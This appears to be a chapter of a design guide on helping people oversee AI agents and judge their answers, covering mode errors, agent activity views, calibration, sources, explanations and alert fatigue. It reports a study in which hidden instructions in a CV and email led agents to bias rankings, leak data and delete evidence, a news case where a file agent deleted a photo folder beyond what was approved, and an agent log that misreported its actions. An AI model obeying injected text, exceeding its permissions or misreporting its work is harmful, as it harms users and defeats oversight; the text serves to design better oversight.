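An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its users didn't expect, or fails to do something they expected. Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in the 1980s, reported that pilots of newly automated airliners often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In an experiment published in 1994, the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods observed 20 airline pilots in a simulator to investigate how such surprises arise. The pilots handled routine tasks well but had trouble in unusual situations where time was short. Most of their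 difficulties came from losing track of which mode the automation was in or not fully understanding how the modes worked.

A mode error usually develops in stages. The user may select a new mode, or the system may change mode as a side effect of something else she did or because the aircraft reached a set altitude. A small label on the display changes, but the user doesn't see it or doesn't work out what it means for her. For a while the system behaves much as it would have in the old mode, so she has no reason to suspect a problem. By the time its behaviour looks wrong, she may have little time to correct it.

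Sarter and Woods pointed out in 1995 that automation had changed the typical mode error. People using simpler machines made the wrong move for the current mode, but when machines act by themselves, people more often fail to step in because they don't know that the machine has started or stopped doing something. The receptionist made the first kind of error when she typed her request, and then had no reason to intervene while the assistant was cancelling.

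People may not notice the mode even when the system displays it. In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots watched basic instruments such as airspeed much more than the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves, and missed changes that the automation made.

### Asiana Flight 214

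On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco. The captain at the controls was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the captain had to judge the descent mainly by eye. He relied on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically, to maintain speed.

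The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the captain selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The display changed to "HOLD", but according to the 2014 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the captain, the instructor and a third pilot observing them all missed the change.

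At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to its target speed of 137 knots and was still slowing, with its engines at idle. The captain expected the autothrottle to add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, as it would have in some other modes. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, roughly 30 knots below its target speed. Three of the 307 people on board died, and 49 were seriously injured.

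The NTSB blamed the crew's management of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed, and the delay in abandoning the landing. It also found that a mode error was more likely because the automation was complex and Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained it well enough. The crew could have caught the problem from the mode label or from the airspeed indicator, which was in front of them throughout, but a pilot who believes the automation is controlling his speed has less reason to check the indicator.

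The label also left the crew to remember what the mode did. "HOLD" could easily suggest that the system was holding the speed steady, whereas "SPEED NOT CONTROLLED" would have told them what they had to do themselves. The clinic's assistant should similarly show "Changes take effect immediately" instead of "Agent mode". After the manager switched modes, the receptionist needed a message beside the box where she types:

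> Since Tuesday, the assistant makes changes as soon as you ask. Before, it showed you a proposal first. Changed by: practice manager.

Even a good message may go unread if the software changes modes often. It is safer to have fewer modes, or to let the receptionist choose between "Propose" and "Change now" each time she sends a request.

### Four ways to follow an agent

Designers can show an agent's work through a live view, a full log, a summary or a list of changes, each of which helps users answer a different question.

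| View | Question it answers | What a user can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | What is it doing now? | Anything that happens while she is looking away |
| Full log | How did it get this result? | One important step among hundreds |
| Summary | What result does it report? | Mistakes the agent didn't detect, and choices it didn't mention |
| List of changes | What is different now? | Work it failed to do, and its reasons for what it did |

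*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. The agent offers a live view, a step-by-step text log with screenshots, and summaries. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave it three tasks to run at the same time. Most wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, so a live view would be of little use to them. When they returned, many found the log long and repetitive.

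One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where the aquarium is. One participant discovered this only because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

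Another task was to add a pizza to an online basket. In one attempt, the log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two. A list of changes would have revealed the mistake if the software had generated it from the basket's contents, but not if the agent had written it from memory. The same applies to a summary, which may also leave out steps the agent took.

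People who oversee agents at work often don't read the full record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. A clearer layout may help them. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of a coding agent's steps with the agent's ordinary terminal output. The paper reports that its 20 participants were faster and more accurate with the visual display when answering multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. But asking where an agent went wrong tells people that there is an error to find, which they wouldn't know in everyday use.

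### Faster checking and false confidence

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter ways of presenting an agent's completed tasks with 12 people. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a text summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because a sensible sequence of steps can include one the agent carried out badly.

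The researchers then combined the specification with the full log. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the original display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. They took an average of 271 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the original display and 230 seconds with the new one. With so few participants, the difference in time could be due to chance.

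The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They therefore caught no more of the agent's mistakes with the new display, and its small advantage came from people wrongly rejecting fewer right answers. Yet when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. With the original, they were clearly more confident in the right answers they accepted, at an average of 5.0. With the new display, their confidence in right and wrong answers was almost equal, so doubt no longer helped them decide what to recheck.

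The ticks may have contributed. The researchers placed them by hand according to the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. A designer could reserve ticks for facts that separate software has confirmed, and label everything else "reported by the agent". The list of assumptions seems more promising, since participants praised it and some used it to find errors. Participants in the study could use the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a better display.

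### Watching an agent use a website

Watching an agent at work can prevent some mistakes while making others harder to see. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people each went through 16 short tasks on imitation websites, with one dark pattern in each task. They did eight themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator doing the task, and could let it continue or reject what it was doing.

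People overseeing the agent avoided a harmful default setting 80% of the time, compared with 33% when they worked alone. For trick questions, the figures were 82% and 45%. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published avoidance rates rose in ten, stayed level in four and fell in two. Each rate comes from only ten to twelve people. Some of the improvement is also due to the agent, Operator, which had avoided the dark pattern or stopped to ask in every task of an earlier test without supervision.

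The people overseeing Operator tended to look only at what it was doing, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the rubbish bags the agent chose, but later noticed that they might be a smaller size and said they would not have picked those bags themselves. After the tasks, people reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they had overseen the agent and 59% when they had worked alone.

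The split screen, which showed the agent's plan as text on one side and the website on the other, made matters worse. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. Tang and colleagues recommend marking the agent's reasons and the options it considered on the web page. A shopping agent could outline the bags it selected and add "cheapest of 14, 30 litres", which would give the user a reason to look at the other 13. They didn't test this. People might also watch a live agent spending their own money more closely than they would watch a recording.

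### Working with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI every day or frequently. Each person completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant or answering emails, with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden instruction in a CV changed how the agent ranked the applicants. In another, a malicious email made the agent leak private information and then delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual.

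Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could correctly describe the problem. Across all participants, including those who received stronger warnings, 14.1% noticed something. However, the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results give groups of 183, 60 and 60. Another table counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, which would still mean that most people noticed nothing.

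Li and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on finishing the task. Those with technical expertise did no better, apparently because they judged the quality of the work without questioning how the agent had produced it. A participant who read a polished shortlist of job applicants had little chance of detecting an instruction hidden in a CV.

A more detailed account from the agent might not have helped, since a compromised agent can write a false log as easily as a false summary. Part of the record has to come from systems the agent doesn't control. In the email task, the mail server could have shown "1 message sent to an address outside the company, then deleted from Sent". That would have revealed the leak, but only to someone who checked the record. The server record would not have revealed the biased shortlist, because the agent changed only its own recommendation.

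### The photographs on the desktop

In February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack* reports that the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. The agent then deleted a folder holding 15 years of his wife's photographs.

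The deletion went beyond what Davidov had approved. In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent said it had been reorganising the photographs when its script deleted what it took to be "a separate empty folder". The script used a command that bypasses the computer's trash. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, had already copied the changes, so the photographs were missing there too. Apple support directed Davidov to a feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he reported watching tens of thousands of files load.

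Wang and colleagues classify this as a case of limited visibility because the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing. The details come from Davidov's own posts. NDTV reproduces one of them in a Hindi report, *एक क्लिक और मिट गई जिंदगी भर की यादें*, and says it has not verified his account.

More messages from the agent would probably not have saved the photographs. The agent believed the folder was empty, so it would have reported removing an empty folder, and Davidov would have had no reason to object. Ordinary software could have checked the file system before running the command, found thousands of files in the folder, and stopped because the agent expected none.

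### A status display for ten steps

Suppose the school secretary asks her assistant to tidy a shared folder. It makes a ten-step plan, and in step 7 it moves every photograph it recognises out of a folder called "Old photos". It now plans to delete that folder because it expects it to be empty, but the folder still contains 96 video clips of school plays. The table shows the assistant's progress when she returns from lunch and how many entries each step adds to the full log.

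| Step | Status | Log entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the files | Done | 1 |
| 2. Sort them by type | Done | 1 |
| 3. Create 6 folders | Done | 6 |
| 4. Move 640 letters | Done | 640 |
| 5. Move 410 invoices | Done | 410 |
| 6. Rename 350 scanned forms | Done | 350 |
| 7. Move 312 photographs | Done | 312 |
| 8. Delete "Old photos" | Waiting for you | 1 |
| 9. Update 25 shortcuts | Not started | 25 |
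| 10. Write a report | Not started | 1 |

The secretary doesn't need most of this at a glance. A small panel can show the answers to the five questions and link to the plan and the log.

| What she needs to know | What the panel shows |
|---|---|
| Mode | Changes take effect immediately |
| In control | You. The assistant has stopped until you answer |
| Done | 7 of 10 steps: 1,362 files moved, 350 renamed, none deleted |
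| Next | Update 25 shortcuts, then write a report |
| Waiting | Delete the folder "Old photos"? The plan expected it to be empty, but it contains 96 files |

The software around the model should take the numbers from the file system. It should show a "Pause" button beside them while the assistant is working, and users can open the permission request from the "Waiting" line.

If the assistant had carried on, the full log would have contained 1,747 entries, only one of which recorded a deletion. A secretary who checked 50 entries at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing it. Reading every entry at one per second would have taken 29 minutes, and she might still have missed the deletion, because "Deleted folder: Old photos" looks as routine as the lines around it. To recognise the danger, she would also have had to know that step 7 had left some files behind. Readers of a chronological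 log have to make such connections themselves, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

The panel works because someone decided in advance to highlight any step that can't be undone and any step where the files don't match the plan. These rules can miss a harmful step that looks reversible. In step 6, the assistant might name the file for a medical consent form after the wrong child. The secretary could correct the name in seconds if she knew about it, but the panel shows only "350 renamed". Whoever did the risk analysis should have identified medical forms as a special case, so that the software compares each new file name with the name on the form and lists any that differ. When a form goes missing, the secretary will still need the full log to find out what the assistant called it.

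## Showing how far an answer can be relied on

The secretary can see from a log that her assistant renamed a consent form, but not whether it chose the right child's name. She also can't easily tell whether its answers to her questions are right, because it writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Designers try to help by adding a confidence percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not certain", links to sources, or an explanation of the answer. In experiments, some of these signals have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while others have made people accept more answers of both kinds.

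### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose the secretary asks the assistant whether each of ten families has paid for the museum trip, and it is right about six of them. Looking up a payment takes her five minutes, and acting on a wrong answer leads to 20 minutes of phone calls and apologies. By the same reasoning as for clarifying questions, checking is worth her time only when the chance of an error is above 25% (5 ÷ 20). The table compares the results of following this rule for three ways the assistant could report its confidence.

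| What the assistant reports | What she does | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| "90% sure" for all ten | Checks none, and acts on four wrong answers | 80 minutes |
| "60% sure" for all ten | Checks all ten | 50 minutes |
| "80% sure" for five, of which four are right, and "40% sure" for five, of which two are right | Checks the second five, and acts on one wrong answer | 45 minutes |

In the first case, she would have lost less time by ignoring the assistant and looking up every payment. Her reasoning was sound, but she started from a false number.

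Researchers measure this kind of fault with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

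The first row has one group and an error of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The other two rows have an error of zero, but when every answer is marked "60% sure", the secretary can't tell which four are wrong. A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the first two rows, which is no better than guessing, and 0.71 for the third.

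### Numerical confidence

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and software can turn some of these into a confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, it can read the probability of each option's letter. For a short answer, it can ask the model whether the answer is true and read the probability of the word "true". A product could also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but research cited in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that this tends to be less accurate. None of these methods easily fits a long reply, which may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder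 to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems.

Chatbots rarely display these probabilities, so users have to judge an answer from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions people were mostly overconfident. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

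These models are old, and they answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly because the researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence. The experiment can't show how well calibrated newer models are, so a team has to measure that on its own users' questions.

The benefit of displaying a percentage is less clear. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. But no group saw the recommendation without the number, so the gain may have come from the recommendation alone. The AI's raw confidence scores were also poorly calibrated, so the researchers had to correct them using separate test examples. A product team would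 need to do the same, and repeat it whenever the model changes.

### Uncertainty in words

People readily understand phrases such as "I'm not sure". In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in replies of three lengths. People were more confident in an answer when its wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident in longer replies, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a designer adds "I'm not sure" but lets the model follow it with three paragraphs of argument, the length may cancel some of the phrase's effect.

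The models wrote these phrases on instruction, regardless of their actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most people knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who replaced the model's answer with their own were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Unlike the secretary, they could not look anything up or ask anyone, so their doubts were of little use.

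Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they should. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it. The researchers tested neither explanation. If either is right, it would be unwise to let the model choose its own expressions of doubt. A team could instead tie fixed phrases to measured error rates. For example, the software could add "Check this before you act" to answers to any kind of question that the assistant gets wrong more than one time in four. If that phrase appears on most answers, users will probably ignore it, as they would a standing disclaimer.

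### Sources

Many systems produce sources by searching a collection of documents, giving the model the most relevant passages, and asking it to list the ones it used. Others let the model write references from memory, so it can invent them. A link to a real document shows only that the system selected it. The document may be about the right subject and still not support the answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested sources and explanations in the same experiment. 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

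| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources alone worked as a good signal should, increasing acceptance of right answers and reducing acceptance of wrong ones.

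Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people ended up with the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The links were also unusually good. The researchers found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

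The best combination depends on how often the assistant is right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate assistant, adding explanations to sources would raise the share of right final answers once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, people would be right 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone, but they would also accept 77% of the assistant's wrong answers with both, compared with 68% with sources alone. A trivia app could reasonably choose both, but a team whose users could be seriously harmed by a wrong answer might prefer sources alone.

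### Explanations

Some explanations describe how a system reached its output, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced it. Chatbots usually give reasons to believe the answer instead, and these may not reflect how the model reached it. Users often don't make this distinction. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people using ChatGPT thought its replies described fairly faithfully how it had worked out the answer.

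A persuasive explanation can also discourage further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one.

Explanations sometimes revealed a mistake. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which might help the majority who overlooked or disregarded them.

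Researchers had found similar effects before chatbots became common. Bansal and colleagues gave each participant one of three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews or answering law school admission questions. Each group had about 100 people. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendation and confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to help people when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and admission questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

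The researchers also tried to improve the explanations, but ones written by a person did no better on the reviews. Another version added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, possibly because they also had to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes, where they saw only the argument for the wrong answer.

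### What happens when doctors use these signals

A persuasive but wrong answer can mislead even experts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The doctors rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because they corrected 110 wrong answers, though they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

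The doctors' ratings of the passages were closely related to whether they then followed the AI. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if at least one passage seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only eight of 23 cases if at least one did.

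The doctors had good reason to take the passages seriously. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought at least one passage supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. The problem was passages that covered the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

The 23 and 25 cases are too few for precise estimates, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the passages. Doctors also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have been more likely to see support for it in them. No group saw the AI's answer without passages, so the study can't show that the passages caused the errors. The AI used Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers but which is weaker than the leading models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might not catch a larger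 share of them.

Other medical studies also found that expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were 80% accurate when the suggestions were right and 20% accurate when they were wrong, while accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

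*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy. The researchers plan to display the system's certainty beside its suggestions.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials of language models in diagnosis. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The paper also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

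### Explanation or cheap checking?

On average, explanations have helped less than many researchers hoped. The hope was that they would reduce overreliance, because a wrong answer should come with a visibly wrong explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of earlier studies. People did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but explanations added only a small gain over advice alone, and studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

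*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), another meta-analysis, found a positive correlation between explainability and trust, though it varied widely between studies. This correlation is not evidence that explanations make AI safer to use. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested interfaces that explain AI advice, including a conversational one. The interfaces increased overreliance, and the paper suggests this may be partly because they also improved users' understanding and raised their trust.

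*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it carefully. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

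In one experiment, 340 people solved mazes with an AI that suggested which of four exits was right and was correct 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the AI's path highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers had expected an effect on the medium mazes too, so checking may have to become much easier before people change their behaviour. In later experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and when people earned more for a right answer.

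This account explains several of the other results. Checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as long as answering the question, so the explanation saves little work. Sources helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues because some people used them to check the facts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less, while people who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. The relationships were small, and the study can't show which came first.

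But the doctors' results suggest that making answers easy to check may not be enough. Checking took them little effort because software had highlighted the relevant sentences, and they had to rate every passage before continuing. Yet they gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. In the maze, anyone who followed a wrong path could see it cross a wall, but a passage about the right disease can look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

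A check therefore needs to be quick and to give a different result when the answer is wrong. An explanation can meet both conditions, as the highlighted path did, but a source can fail the second. Cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they accept an answer, may get more people to check, but it can't improve the evidence they find.

### Choosing a signal

A design team can start by asking what a user could check in the time she has. The team should then try that check on a typical wrong answer to see whether it exposes the mistake. If it does, the product should put the evidence next to the answer and any explanation below it. If the user can't check the answer but could ask a colleague, wait or choose a safer option, a confidence signal may help her decide, provided the team has measured its calibration on similar questions. If she can do none of these, showing her that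 the answer may be wrong gives her nothing to act on, and the product should direct her to someone who can help. The table applies this to the school secretary.

| What she can check | Example question | What to show | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record, in seconds | Has this family paid for the trip? | The payment entry, with its date and purpose | The payment was for another child |
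| A short passage | May a neighbour collect a pupil? | The sentence of the school's policy that decides it | An exception appears on the next page |
| A few simple steps | What will the coach cost per pupil? | The sum, with a link to each figure | The sum leaves out the driver's parking |
| Nothing, but she can ask a colleague | Does this email raise a welfare concern? | The assistant's measured reliability, and whom to ask | She stops noticing a warning that appears too often |
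| Nothing, and she has to act now | Can this child safely take this medicine? | No answer, and the nurse's phone number | The nurse is away |

Microsoft advises teams to consider whether new users know enough to spot a mistake, since a signal that works for experts may fail for people who know less. Teams should also watch people use the signal with both right and wrong answers, because a design that leads users to reject more wrong answers may also lead them to reject more right ones.

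Many replies combine several claims that need different signals. If the secretary asks whether Maya can go on the museum trip, "Yes, 92% sure" doesn't tell her which part is in doubt. The assistant could reply:

> Payment: received on 3 May. Open the payment record.
> Consent: her father signed the form on 6 May. Open the form.
> Inhaler: I can't tell whether her care plan is current. Ask the school nurse before Friday.

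She can confirm the first two lines in under a minute and spend the rest of her time finding the nurse.

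## Warnings and deliberate pauses

A signal beside an answer helps only if the secretary looks at it. When she might not, a designer can have the interface interrupt her. An alert interrupts her when the software detects a possible problem, such as an urgent message in a pile she is about to archive. A deliberate pause makes her think before she accepts the assistant's advice, whether or not the software has detected a problem. Both take up her time, and people stop paying attention to interruptions that come too often.

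### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose the mailbox assistant checks every incoming message for a danger to a child, such as a new allergy, and one message in 1,000 mentions one. The assistant detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 mention a danger, and the assistant flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Only 1.8% of its 5,085 alerts are real, so the secretary sees about 55 false alarms for each real one.

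The share is this low because dangerous messages are rare (they have a low base rate). Harmless messages outnumber them by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces far more false alarms than real ones. The table shows how three changes to the alarm would affect the result.

| Design | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
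| Detects every danger | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless messages | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Checks only 4,000 messages from new senders, which contain 80 of the dangers | 72 | 196 | 27% |

Perfect detection barely changes what the secretary sees. Checking only the riskier messages helps most, but the assistant then misses 28 dangers instead of 10.

If she receives 100 messages a day, she will get about five alerts a day, with a real one roughly every 11 working days. There is an even chance that her first 39 alerts will all be false. By the second week, she may have dismissed every alert and been right each time.

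Dismissing alerts can be sensible. If checking an alert takes a minute, she spends almost an hour on checks for each danger she finds. That is worth it to catch a child's allergy, but not a late invoice. But if both alerts look alike, she will learn to dismiss both with the same quick click. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this in hospitals as a form of automatism, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook the real ones.

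A less sensitive alarm can therefore protect people better. If the secretary opens only one alert in five, at random, she finds 18 of the 100 dangers with the original alarm. An alarm that detected 70% of dangers but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless messages would produce about seven false alarms for each real one. If she opened half of the alerts as a result, she would find 35 of the dangers.

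### Alert fatigue in hospitals

The largest body of evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns a doctor when a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by too many alerts. Researchers usually infer it from how often people override alerts.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, but a published review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), gives a higher figure of 90%. High override rates are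 not inevitable, since *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that doctors using one Saudi system accepted 71% to 78% of its medication alerts.

Overriding an alert can be reasonable. Pharmaceutical Press summarises a study of an emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts (about 7%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and in most cases they were right to. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may also override an alert and still act on it later, for example by ordering a heart test.

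Other overrides do put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers judged 32% of a sample of 496 overrides inappropriate, including some that could have caused a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the inappropriate share may have been lower among other clinicians.

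It is harder to show that the number of alerts causes the overrides. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found a similar pattern for painkillers but offers another explanation. The software repeated its alert when doctors renewed a prescription, and they may have overridden these repeats because they often knew by then that the patient tolerated the drug.

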